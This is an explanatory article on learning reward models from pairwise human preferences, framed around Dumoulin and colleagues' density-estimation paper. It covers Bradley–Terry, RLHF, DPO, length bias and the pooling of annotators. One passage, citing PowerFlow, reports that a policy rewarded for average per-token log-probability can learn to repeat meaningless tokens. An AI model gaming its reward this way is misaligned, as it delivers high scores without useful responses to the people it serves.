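# Reward learning from pairwise preferences as density estimation

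## How language models are trained on comparisons, and what the paper proposes

Learning from pairwise preferences is a way to tune a language model using human judgments. People compare two of the model's outputs, usually answers to the same prompt, and say which is better. Developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, a function that scores each output, and then adjust the language model to write higher-scoring outputs.

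The training data usually record only which output won, not why it won, and often not who chose it. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin et al., 2023) argues that, under a standard assumption about how people choose, a reward model trained on a person's comparisons learns a probability distribution over outputs that describes that person's choices. Density estimation, the term in the title, means estimating a probability distribution from data. The paper, by Vincent Dumoulin, Daniel D. Johnson, Pablo Samuel Castro, Hugo Larochelle and Yann Dauphin, comes from Google DeepMind. It appeared as a preprint in November 2023 and in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024.

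### From comparisons to scores

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first fits the reward model and then uses it to tune the language model.

The raw material is a set of triplets: an output $x_A$, an output $x_B$, and a label $y$ that equals 1 if the annotator preferred $x_A$ and 0 otherwise. An annotator is the person, or simulated person, who says which of two outputs is better. (The prompt matters too, of course, but the same formulas hold for each prompt separately, so the notation can leave it out.) To get from labels to scores, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. Almost always they take the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952:

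$$P(x_A \succ x_B) = \sigma\big(r(x_A) - r(x_B)\big) = \frac{e^{r(x_A)}}{e^{r(x_A)} + e^{r(x_B)}}$$

Here $r(x)$ is the score of output $x$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The log-odds of preferring one output to another equal the difference of their scores. If the scores are equal, the annotator is equally likely to pick either output. A score difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring output a 73% chance of being picked, and a difference of 3 gives it a 95% chance. The model therefore allows for noise, since an annotator who likes $x_A$ more will still sometimes pick $x_B$, especially when their scores are close.

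Training then minimizes the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the comparisons:

$$-\,y \log P(x_A \succ x_B) - (1-y)\log\big(1 - P(x_A \succ x_B)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model currently scores $x_A$ one point higher than $x_B$. If the annotator picked $x_A$, the loss on that comparison is 0.31. If the annotator picked $x_B$, the loss is 1.31, and the next training step moves the scores toward each other. Minimizing this loss means choosing the scores that make the observed labels most probable. In practice, $r$ is a language model with one extra layer on top that outputs a single number.

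The formula depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score leaves each predicted probability unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the zero point of the scale.

### From scores to a tuned policy

A language model assigns a probability to every possible output. When researchers treat its tuning as reinforcement learning, they call the model a policy, $\pi(x)$. The pretrained model, $\pi_{\text{pre}}(x)$, is the model before it is tuned on preferences, though developers have usually already trained it on some example answers.

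Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that if the only goal is to maximize the average score, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring output. This would be so even if the scores captured human preferences perfectly. In practice, a reward model is also accurate only for outputs like those in its training data, and a policy that drifts far from the pretrained model soon produces outputs unlike those.

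Developers therefore add a penalty for drifting, which they measure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{pre}}) = \sum_x \pi(x) \log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{pre}}(x)}$$

This is the average, over outputs that the policy writes, of the log of how much more probable the policy makes them than the pretrained model did. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If the pretrained model gives two outputs a probability of one half each, a 90–10 policy has a divergence of 0.37 and a policy that always writes the same one has a divergence of 0.69. The tuning stage then maximizes

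$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{pre}}),$$

where the positive number $\beta$ sets the price of drifting.

This problem has an exact solution. Define a new distribution by reweighting the pretrained model,

$$\pi_r(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{pre}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_x \pi_{\text{pre}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. A line of algebra turns the objective into $\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi_r$. So the optimum is $\pi_r$ itself, in which each output keeps its pretrained probability times a factor that grows with its score. At $\beta = 1$, a lead of one point multiplies an output's odds against its rival by 2.7. At $\beta = 0.1$ it multiplies them by about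 22,000.

The optimal policy is hard to compute from the formula because $Z$ is a sum over every text the model could generate. RLHF instead approximates it by trial and error. The policy generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses the scores to adjust the policy's probabilities.

### Direct preference optimization

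Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around both the sampling and the separate reward model. They read the formula for the optimum backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

$$r(x) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_r(x)}{\pi_{\text{pre}}(x)} + \beta \log Z.$$

Every policy is thus the optimal policy for some reward function, and the formula says which. The awkward $Z$ is still there, but it is the same for both outputs in a comparison, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference of their scores. In the difference it cancels. If $x_w$ is the output that won a comparison and $x_l$ the one that lost, the reward loss becomes a loss on the policy:

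$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(x_w)}{\pi_{\text{pre}}(x_w)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(x_l)}{\pi_{\text{pre}}(x_l)}\right)$$

This is direct preference optimization (DPO). Each training step raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, and the step is larger when the policy currently ranks the loser above the winner. Rafailov and colleagues found that dropping this weighting could make the language model degenerate. The loss depends only on the gap between the winner and the loser, so the winner's own probability can fall during training as long as the loser's falls faster, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 6* of his 2026 course on RLHF.

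Developers still use both tools in 2026. In his online textbook, the *RLHF Book*, Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry reward model the most common kind and says most preference tuning relies on it. RLHF is now one part of post-training, alongside supervised tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, includes a stage of reinforcement learning against a Bradley–Terry reward model, but cautions that the model's scores are noisy and a higher score does not always mean a better response. Language models that act as judges are a growing alternative, according to *IRPM* (2026).

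DPO tends to be a middle step in training. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a short DPO run after distillation and before reinforcement learning. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models went through supervised tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Lambert concludes that developers can get a solid model out of DPO but need other methods to build the very best models.

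The comparisons have changed more than the formulas. Lambert reports that strong language models label most modern DPO data. For 125,000 of OLMo 3's pairs, the developers labeled a large model's answer the winner and a much smaller model's answer the loser, without anyone comparing the two. Those labels come from a rule, so there is no annotator to learn about. The question of what comparisons reveal about a person still matters where people, or models that imitate them, do the choosing.

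### The Luce choice rule

Psychologists have their own way of writing the Bradley–Terry model. In the Luce choice rule, named after the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce, each option has a positive weight, and people choose between two options in proportion to their weights:

$$P(x_A \succ x_B) = \frac{p^*(x_A)}{p^*(x_A) + p^*(x_B)}$$

If $r(x) = \log p^*(x)$, this is the Bradley–Terry formula, since $e^{\log p^*(x)} = p^*(x)$. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, as does adding a constant to all the scores. So if the weights have a finite sum, we can scale them to sum to 1, which makes them a probability distribution. Dumoulin and colleagues call it the annotator's implicit preference distribution. The assumption is only that annotators choose as if they had this distribution in their heads.

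Take an annotator who compares three outputs, A, B and C, and whose implicit preference distribution gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Comparison | Probability that the first wins | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67 | 2 to 1 | 0.69 |
| B against C | 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 | 3 to 1 | 1.10 |
| A against C | 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.86 | 6 to 1 | 1.79 |

The log-odds of choosing A over C are the sum of the log-odds for A over B and B over C, 0.69 + 1.10 = 1.79. The rates at which this annotator chooses A over B and B over C therefore determine the rate for A over C. If an annotator chose A over B 67% of the time and B over C 75% of the time, but A over C only 60% of the time, no set of scores could reproduce all three rates.

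One can also work backward from the comparisons to the original distribution. A reward model that fits these comparisons perfectly might give A, B and C the scores 1.79, 1.10 and 0. Exponentiating the scores gives 6, 3 and 1, and dividing each by their total of 10 gives the original probabilities, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Dumoulin and colleagues apply the same step to reward models in general.

### Where the idea came from

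The idea that choices between pairs could reveal a whole distribution comes from cognitive science. In *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People* (2007), Sanborn and Griffiths used a sampling algorithm to study what people have in mind when they think of a category such as "giraffe". The algorithm, Markov chain Monte Carlo, holds one object at a time, proposes a random change to it, and accepts or rejects the change with a certain probability. If those probabilities are right, the objects it passes through are in the long run samples from the distribution of interest. One valid choice, the Barker acceptance function, accepts a proposal $x'$ over the current $x$ with probability $p(x')/(p(x') + p(x))$. This is the Luce choice rule again, so Sanborn and Griffiths had a person accept or reject each proposal by asking which of two objects belonged to the category.

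The researchers tested the method on a distribution they already knew. They taught participants to tell farmed fish, whose heights followed a bell curve, from ocean fish, which could be any height. The participants then picked the farmed fish from pairs on a screen. Across four groups of ten, their choices recovered the average height well but gave a spread that was somewhat too wide. In a demonstration with stick figures that varied in nine dimensions, one person's choices led to recognizable giraffes, horses, cats and dogs.

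These are actual human choices, so they are valuable evidence for the rule. But the results leave out ten of the fifty people recruited, eight of them because their chains of choices never crossed, which was the test for whether the method had settled. Participants were also asked which fish came from the farm rather than which fish they preferred. Preferences may be less orderly than such judgments. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert lists drift during labeling, dependence on framing, and cycles among the reasons a single score cannot capture them.

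Sanborn and Griffiths also saw that the recovered distribution depends on the assumed choice rule. Some people choose more decisively than the Luce choice rule predicts, as if they first raised each weight to a power $\gamma$ greater than 1. The method then recovers $p^\gamma$ instead of $p$, which has its peaks in the right places but is too narrow around them.

The other source is work on tuning language models. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) compares reward maximization with distribution matching, in which one writes down a target distribution and trains the policy to resemble it. The paper proves that tuning with a KL penalty does both, because maximizing the penalized reward is the same as minimizing the KL divergence from the policy to $\pi_{\text{pre}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}/Z$. The reward and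 $\beta$ determine this target, so it isn't chosen freely. In the Bayesian version of the argument, Korbak and colleagues treat the pretrained model as a prior belief, the exponentiated reward as evidence, and the tuned policy as an approximation to the updated belief.

Both accounts take a reward function as given, without addressing where it came from or what it implies about the annotator. Dumoulin and colleagues set out to answer these questions.

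### Three contributions

Dumoulin and colleagues show that the standard way of training a reward model estimates the annotator's implicit preference distribution if the annotator follows the Luce choice rule. They extend the result to a wider family of choice rules, called preference behavior distribution equations (PBDEs), in which an output's score is $f(x)\log p(x) + g(x)$ with $f(x)$ positive. They prove that a policy trained under the annotator's own equation has the implicit preference distribution as its optimum. They also show that annotator misspecification, an unintended mismatch between how annotators choose and how the learning method assumes they choose, can produce badly tuned policies. This can happen, for example, when the method treats two people with opposite tastes as one.

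## What the reward model learns from a single annotator

### From matching choices to matching scores

Dumoulin and colleagues base their theorems on Lemma 1. Suppose an annotator picks $x_A$ over $x_B$ with probability $\sigma(\chi(x_A) - \chi(x_B))$, where $\chi(x)$ is a hidden score, and a model predicts these choices with the same formula but its own scores, $\omega(x)$. They prove that if the model's predictions are as good as possible on every pair, its scores equal the annotator's up to an additive constant.

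The proof starts from the loss. Averaging the cross-entropy over the annotator's random choices gives the KL divergence between the annotator's choice probabilities and the model's, plus a term that depends only on the annotator. The loss is therefore lowest when the two probabilities agree on every pair. The logistic function never takes the same value twice, so equal probabilities mean equal score differences, $\chi(x_A) - \chi(x_B) = \omega(x_A) - \omega(x_B)$. Rearranging gives

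$$\chi(x_A) - \omega(x_A) = \chi(x_B) - \omega(x_B).$$

The left side depends only on $x_A$ and the right side only on $x_B$, yet they are equal for any two outputs. The gap between $\chi$ and $\omega$ is therefore the same number $C$ for every output, so $\chi(x) = \omega(x) + C$.

Theorem 1 applies this to an annotator who follows the Luce choice rule, whose hidden score is $\log p^*(x)$. The model's score is the reward $r(x)$. The lemma gives $\log p^*(x) = r(x) + C$, and exponentiating gives

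$$e^{r(x)} \propto p^*(x).$$

The unknown constant doesn't matter, because we can rescale the exponentiated rewards to sum to 1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, notes that practitioners often fix the scale's zero point with a constraint like this.

### What the theorem requires

Besides the Luce choice rule, Theorem 1 requires unlimited data, a nonzero probability of sampling every pair, and a reward model that reaches the global minimum of the loss.

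When the set of outputs is finite, the condition on pairs is stricter than necessary. As in the three-output example, the rates for some pairs determine the rates for others. But if no chain of comparisons links two groups of outputs, raising every score in one group by the same amount doesn't change any prediction for the compared pairs. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) build on this to define connectivity, which measures how well the training comparisons determine the scores that matter at test time. They trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them on the same general-purpose comparisons, which another reward model had labeled. The two safety-focused datasets had low connectivity to the test and gave 74% and 75% accuracy. A third, SHP, had smaller gaps between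 scores but much higher connectivity, and gave 78%.

Pukdee and colleagues also prove that if no set of scores fits the choices, training finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to them in KL divergence, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. Exponentiating that model's scores still gives a distribution, but it no longer reproduces the annotator's choices. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted choice probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points when the choices did not fit a Bradley–Terry model, compared with 2.8 points when they did.

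Dumoulin and colleagues tested Theorem 1 on a simulated annotator whose outputs are numbers between −10 and 10. The annotator's implicit preference distribution has a narrow peak at −2.5, with two fifths of the probability, and a wider one at 2.5, with the other three fifths. The researchers drew 32,768 pairs of numbers uniformly at random and simulated a Luce choice for each. They trained a neural network with four layers of 64 units as the reward model. After they exponentiated and rescaled its output, the resulting curve was close to the true distribution and reproduced both peaks.

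This confirms the algebra in an easy case, with many comparisons for a single dimension. The paper's language experiment uses the same number of comparisons, but a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and texts of up to 50 tokens allow about $10^{224}$ possible sequences. Dumoulin and colleagues suggest two reasons why tuning still works with so little data. Pretrained models may propose mostly sensible text, which leaves far less to learn, or a rough estimate of the distribution may be enough to steer a model.

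With limited data, a flexible model can also fail badly. *Preferential Normalizing Flows* (Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami, 2024) fits a density directly to comparisons and reports that maximizing the likelihood alone could make the probability collapse onto a small region or move to regions without data. Avoiding this required a prior, a built-in preference for certain densities.

### From a distribution to a policy

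If $p^*$ is the distribution we want, the simplest way to get a policy is to skip the separate reward model and set $r(x) = \log \pi(x)$. The policy's probabilities already sum to 1, which forces the constant to zero, so at the global minimum $\pi = p^*$. The loss on a comparison is then

$$-\log \frac{\pi(x_w)}{\pi(x_w) + \pi(x_l)},$$

where $x_w$ is the winner and $x_l$ the loser.

One can instead train a reward model and then a policy, but the choice of objective matters. For the earlier annotator, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for A, B and C, maximizing the average of $\log p^*(x)$ alone would give a policy that always writes A. The remedy is to add the policy's entropy, $H(\pi) = -\sum_x \pi(x)\log\pi(x)$, which is larger when the policy spreads its probability more evenly. With a weight of exactly 1,

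$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log p^*(x)] + H(\pi) = -D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p^*),$$

and the maximum is at $\pi = p^*$. A weight of one half would give probabilities proportional to $p^*(x)^2$, or about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, derive the entropy bonus by starting from the requirement that the policy match the reward model's distribution. They show that the penalty on the policy must then be $-\log \pi(x)$, whose average is the entropy, apart from some less important terms. When they tuned Llama-2-7B with a version of this penalty adapted to natural language, the match was still far from exact, but the KL divergence between the policy and the reward model's distribution fell from 2.23 under standard RLHF to 1.57.

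### Is the distribution worth sampling from?

Theorem 1 adds nothing to the Bradley–Terry model when the set of outputs is finite. Exponentiating and normalizing any scores gives a distribution that predicts the same choices, so no comparison data could favor the Bradley–Terry model over the implicit preference distribution. The substantive claim is that a good policy would sample from $p^*$. This would mean that if an annotator picks A over B two times out of three, the model that serves them best writes A twice as often as B.

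Xiao and colleagues support matching with the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. The chain needs to know whether customers split 90–10 or 20–80, and it can't learn the proportions from a model that always picks the majority's choice. But those proportions describe a group of people. When one person chooses inconsistently, the cause may be a real taste for variety or just a mistake. Someone who picks a correct proof over a flawed one 90% of the time presumably doesn't want a flawed proof one time in ten. Dumoulin and colleagues themselves say it is not obvious that $p^*$ is a good policy.

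Another problem is that comparisons concern individual outputs, while sampling also depends on how many similar outputs there are. Suppose B comes in ten paraphrases, each with a weight of 0.3, while A still has 0.6 and C has 0.1. The annotator still prefers A to any version of B by two to one, but the weights now total 3.7, so a policy that samples from them writes A only 16% of the time.

### The unknown noise level

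Sanborn and Griffiths' warning about people who choose more decisively than the Luce choice rule predicts applies to reward models too. Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2025), in *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, treat a choice as a noisy judgment. The annotator adds random noise to $\log p(x)$ for each option and picks the higher total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) with scale $s$, then

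$$P(x_A \succ x_B) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log p(x_A) - \log p(x_B)}{s}\right).$$

This is the Luce choice rule with weights $p(x)^{1/s}$. Doubling the noise and squaring the distribution leaves every choice probability the same, so comparisons alone determine $p$ only up to an unknown power. The choice rates in the three-output example fit probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 if $s = 1$, but they fit about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 equally well if $s = 2$. The ranking is the same for any $s$, but the proportions depend on it. Mikkola and colleagues state that exact recovery requires knowing both the type of noise and its level, and their method assumes both are known.

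With that assumption, they can learn fairly complicated densities from hundreds to thousands of comparisons. They train a diffusion model, which turns random noise into samples, on both the winning and losing options. The winners are more spread out than $p$ because a mediocre option often beats a worse one. The method therefore estimates how much to sharpen the winners' distribution at each point. The main tests used simulated annotators and 1,000 comparisons per dimension. On a crescent-shaped target in two dimensions, the distance between the estimated and true densities fell from 1.37 with the researchers' earlier method to 0.37. On a bell curve in 16 dimensions, it fell only from 5.50 to 5.00.

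Assuming the wrong noise level did limited damage. When the annotator's noise was about six times what the method assumed, the error on the crescent rose from 0.37 to 0.60, and when it was about an eighth of the assumed level, the error hardly changed. But the error depends on how far probability has to move, so it may not reflect peaks that are in the right place but too sharp.

The researchers also tried an annotator they hadn't programmed, asking the language model Claude 3 Haiku 220 questions about which of two descriptions better fit houses in California. The recovered distribution averaged 6.7 rooms per house, compared with 5.4 in the housing data. Nobody knows what distribution Haiku's answers should have revealed, so the gap could come from Haiku or from the method.

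### Putting the target model into the choice rule

Yun, Kim and colleagues explicitly assume a link between choices and the desired policy in *Alignment as Distribution Learning*, later retitled *Beyond RLHF* (2025). They posit an ideal language model $\pi^*$ and assume that annotators choose by the Luce rule with weights $\pi^*(x)^\gamma$. The exponent $\gamma$ has the same role as $1/s$, and the developer must pick it, usually between 0 and 1.

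The researchers can then prove how fast training approaches the ideal model. One of their methods finds the policy under which the observed choices are most probable. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its error after $n$ comparisons satisfies

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \frac{C}{\gamma^2}\cdot\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

averaged over prompts, where $\hat\pi$ is the trained policy, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies, and $C$ is larger when the outputs shown to annotators poorly represent what $\pi^*$ would write. Doubling the data halves the bound. Theorem 1 has no such rate, but this one comes at a price. The candidates must be finite in number and include $\pi^*$, and their log-probabilities must stay within a fixed range. The bound also hides a constant that grows exponentially with that range. Whole texts can differ in log-probability by hundreds,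 so the guarantee is probably very loose for real language models.

Another of their methods is RLHF with an entropy bonus, for which they prove a better bound. They argue that standard RLHF cannot converge to $\pi^*$ under their assumption, because a fixed KL penalty keeps the policy tied to the pretrained model no matter how much data there is, and shrinking the penalty to zero makes the policy collapse onto the top-scoring output. The bonus made little difference on a summarization task with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, where GPT-4 preferred the policy's summaries to human ones 84% of the time with the bonus and 82% without it. Win rates measure quality, so they don't show whether the policy recovered anyone's distribution.

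### A wider family of choice rules

In Dumoulin and colleagues' wider family, the preference behavior distribution equations (PBDEs), an output's score is

$$\Omega_{p}(x) = f(x)\log p(x) + g(x), \qquad f(x) > 0,$$

with choices still following $\sigma(\Omega_p(x_A) - \Omega_p(x_B))$. The function $f$ sets how strongly an output's probability affects its score, and $g$ adds an advantage or handicap unrelated to $p$. The Luce rule has $f = 1$ and $g = 0$.

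Theorem 2 states that if the annotator and the policy follow the same PBDE, the global minimum of the loss is at $\pi = p^*$. By Lemma 1, the two scores differ by a constant:

$$f(x)\log p^*(x) + g(x) = f(x)\log \pi(x) + g(x) + C.$$

The $g$ terms cancel, which leaves $p^*(x) = \pi(x)\,e^{C/f(x)}$. Summing both sides over all outputs gives

$$1 = \sum_x \pi(x)\, e^{C/f(x)}.$$

The right side is an average of the factors $e^{C/f(x)}$. Since $f$ is positive, these factors would all be greater than 1 if $C$ were positive and all less than 1 if $C$ were negative. In either case their average could not equal 1, so $C = 0$ and the policy equals $p^*$.

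The theorem requires the right $f$ and $g$, but the comparisons don't determine them. On a finite set of outputs, any positive $f$ and any $g$ can explain the same scores if we change $p^*$ to match.

### What DPO converges to

DPO scores an output by $\beta\log\pi(x) - \beta\log\pi_{\text{pre}}(x)$, which is a PBDE with $f = \beta$ and $g = -\beta\log\pi_{\text{pre}}(x)$. By Theorem 2, DPO recovers $p^*$ if the annotator follows this rule and judges outputs by how much more probable they are under $p^*$ than under the pretrained model. Dumoulin and colleagues suggest that people might do this if they discount the fluency that the pretrained model already provides.

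If the annotator follows the Luce rule instead, the reward is $\log p^*(x)$ up to a constant, and the earlier formula for the optimal policy becomes

$$\pi(x) \propto \pi_{\text{pre}}(x)\, p^*(x)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose the pretrained model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Luce annotator's $p^*$ | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
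| DPO, $\beta = 2$ | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| DPO, $\beta = 1$ | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.05 |

No value of $\beta$ gives exactly 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At $\beta = 2$, B even has a higher probability than A, although the annotator prefers A. But an annotator who followed DPO's rule and whose $p^*$ was the row for $\beta = 1$ would make exactly the same choices. We therefore can't tell from the data whether DPO has recovered the annotator's distribution or mixed it with the pretrained model's, because that depends on which rule we assume the annotator follows.

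Dumoulin and colleagues tested the formula on the two-peaked annotator, using a broad bell curve as the pretrained model. The tuned models matched the predicted curves with $\beta$ at 1, 4 and 16. They also give a PBDE for the policy that leads to $\pi_{\text{pre}}(x)^{1-\alpha}\,p^*(x)^{\alpha}$ when the annotator follows the Luce rule. Unlike with DPO, the result moves from the pretrained model all the way to $p^*$ as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1.

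All these limits assume that the policy can represent any distribution. Real language models can't, because they have far fewer parameters than there are possible texts. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example in which three responses have true scores of 2, 3 and 1, and the policy has a single parameter that can make the first response more likely only by making the second less likely. If most comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO makes the first more likely, so the second, which is the best, becomes less likely than it was before tuning. This happens even with unlimited data from an annotator who fits the Bradley–Terry model perfectly.

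### Length bias

The plain Luce rule has a particular problem with text because a language model's probability for a text is the product of its token probabilities, so longer texts almost always have lower probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.1, a 10-token sentence is $10^{20}$ times as probable as a 30-token one. A model can still write mostly long sentences because there are so many more of them, which is the paraphrase problem on a much larger scale.

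To show the effect, Dumoulin and colleagues trained three language models on news sentences: one only on short sentences (up to 20 tokens), one only on long sentences (30 to 50 tokens), and one on all lengths below 50 tokens. They used each model's distribution as the $p^*$ of a simulated annotator, then had the annotators compare short sentences with long ones.

| Sentences behind the annotator's $p^*$ | Prefers short to long, plain Luce rule | Prefers short to long, length-normalized rule |
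|---|---|---|
| Short | 100% | 100% |
| Long | 97% | 5% |
| All lengths | 99% | 36% |

Under the plain rule, an annotator built entirely from long sentences picks the short sentence 97% of the time. The length-normalized rule lowers this to 5% by replacing each weight $p^*(x)$ with $p^*(x)^{1/|x|}$, where $|x|$ is the number of tokens, so the score becomes the average log-probability per token. This rule is a PBDE with $f(x) = 1/|x|$ and $g(x) = 0$, so Theorem 2 still applies.

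The argument for the new rule is that it gives more plausible results. The experiment involves no people, but Dumoulin and colleagues note that real feedback datasets lean slightly toward longer responses, which fits poorly with the plain rule.

DPO has a related problem because it sums log-ratios over all the tokens in a response. *Limite 1B* uses the average per token instead, with $\beta = 5$, so that a difference in length doesn't create a difference in reward. This too is a PBDE, with $f(x) = \beta/|x|$ and $g(x) = -\beta\log\pi_{\text{pre}}(x)/|x|$. Penalizing length directly seems only a partial fix. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that in 11 of 12 settings where Park and colleagues had added a length penalty to DPO, length still explained 19 to 37% of the variation in the policy's implicit reward.

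Averaging log-probability per token also has a risk. *PowerFlow* (2026), which tunes models toward text to which they already assign high probability, warns that a policy rewarded for this average can learn to repeat meaningless tokens, because repetition is easy to predict. Human comparisons, which PowerFlow doesn't use, might penalize such text, but a high average clearly doesn't guarantee a good response.

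## What goes wrong when annotators with different tastes are pooled

The results so far assume a single annotator. Real preference datasets combine the choices of many people, often without recording who made which choice, and developers fit one reward model to all of them. *PEBS* (2026) points out that such a model describes an average rater who matches no individual annotator. Dumoulin and colleagues treat this as a case of annotator misspecification, because the training method assumes one annotator when there are several.

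### One annotator with two tastes, or two annotators

Their example is coffee. Annotator 1 likes it iced and annotator 2 likes it hot. Temperatures run from −10 to 10 on an arbitrary scale. Annotator 1's implicit preference distribution, $p_1^*$, is a narrow bell curve around −2.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25. Annotator 2's, $p_2^*$, is a wider one around 2.5 with a standard deviation of 1. For each comparison, the simulation picks annotator 1 with probability 2/5 or annotator 2 with probability 3/5, offers two coffees at random temperatures, and records the choice but not who made it. The pooled data therefore follow an average of two choice probabilities:

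$$P(x_A \succ x_B) = \frac{2}{5}\cdot\frac{p_1^*(x_A)}{p_1^*(x_A)+p_1^*(x_B)} + \frac{3}{5}\cdot\frac{p_2^*(x_A)}{p_2^*(x_A)+p_2^*(x_B)}$$

It is easy to confuse this with a single annotator who likes both iced and hot coffee. That person has one distribution with two peaks, $p^* = \frac{2}{5}p_1^* + \frac{3}{5}p_2^*$, and applies the Luce rule to it. This is the two-peaked annotator from the test of Theorem 1. The two cases use the same curves and the same weights, but they give very different choices:

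| Comparison | One annotator who likes both | Two annotators, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Iced (−2.5) over lukewarm (0) | 98% | 40% |
| Hot (2.5) over lukewarm (0) | 96% | 57% |
| Iced (−2.5) over hot (2.5) | 73% | 40% |

The single annotator almost always rejects lukewarm coffee, but in the pooled data lukewarm beats iced 60% of the time because annotator 2 picks whichever coffee is closer to hot.

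### Why no set of scores fits the pooled choices

Pooled choices can violate the Bradley–Terry model even when each annotator's choices fit it. Suppose half the annotators choose x over y and y over z with probability 0.9 each, while the other half are indifferent among all three. The pooled rates are then 0.70 for x over y and 0.70 for y over z, or odds of 7 to 3 each time. If the pooled choices fit a Bradley–Terry model, these odds would multiply, and x would beat z with odds of 49 to 9, a probability of 0.84. But the first half choose x over z with odds of 81 to 1, a probability of 0.99, and the other half do so with probability 0.5, so the actual pooled rate is 0.74.

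The gap arises because pooling averages probabilities, while the Bradley–Terry model adds log-odds. A probability can't exceed 1, so half the annotators' very strong preference for x over z moves the average only a little. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) also proves that a mixture of Bradley–Terry annotators need not fit any single Bradley–Terry model.

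Training still finds the closest Bradley–Terry model. If the three pairs are equally common, that model predicts rates of 0.66, 0.66 and 0.79, while the true rates are 0.70, 0.70 and 0.74. If nobody compares x with z, the model fits the other two rates exactly but predicts 0.84 for the missing pair, whose true rate is 0.74. A perfect fit to the training data therefore does not show that the scores are right.

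Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem. Pukdee and colleagues simulated choices that no Bradley–Terry model fits. With about a thousand times as many comparisons, the learned scores came 71% closer to those of the best Bradley–Terry model, but the error in the predicted choice probabilities fell by only about a third.

They also prove that the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly when the winners come from one distribution and the losers, independently, from another. Pairs like OLMo 3's, which use a large model's answer as the winner and a small model's as the loser, should meet this condition by construction if the two models generate their answers independently. Pairs are not guaranteed to meet it when a crowd of people chooses the winners.

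Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give a general test. Let $W(a,b)$ be the log-odds of the pooled rate at which $a$ beats $b$. If a single reward function fits the data, then for any three outputs

$$W(x,y) + W(y,z) + W(z,x) = 0,$$

because the score differences cancel around the loop. In the example above, the sum is 0.85 + 0.85 − 1.07 = 0.63. Pooled preferences can even run in a circle. Suppose three equal groups always follow the rankings x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. Then x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x, each two thirds of the time. The sum is 2.08, and if all pairs are equally common, the best-fitting scores are all the same.

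Dong and colleagues prove that such inconsistencies impose a minimum loss that grows with the square of this sum. A reward model that distinguishes outputs more finely cannot remove the inconsistencies, because they are in the pooled choices. However, the proof covers only reward models whose predictions are never further from 0.5 than the pooled rates. It therefore excludes the best fit for x, y and z, which predicts 0.79 where the pooled rate is 0.74.

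### Lukewarm coffee

Dumoulin and colleagues tuned a model on the pooled coffee comparisons using the plain Luce rule, as if one person had made them all. The tuned model generated lukewarm temperatures, missing both annotators' peaks.

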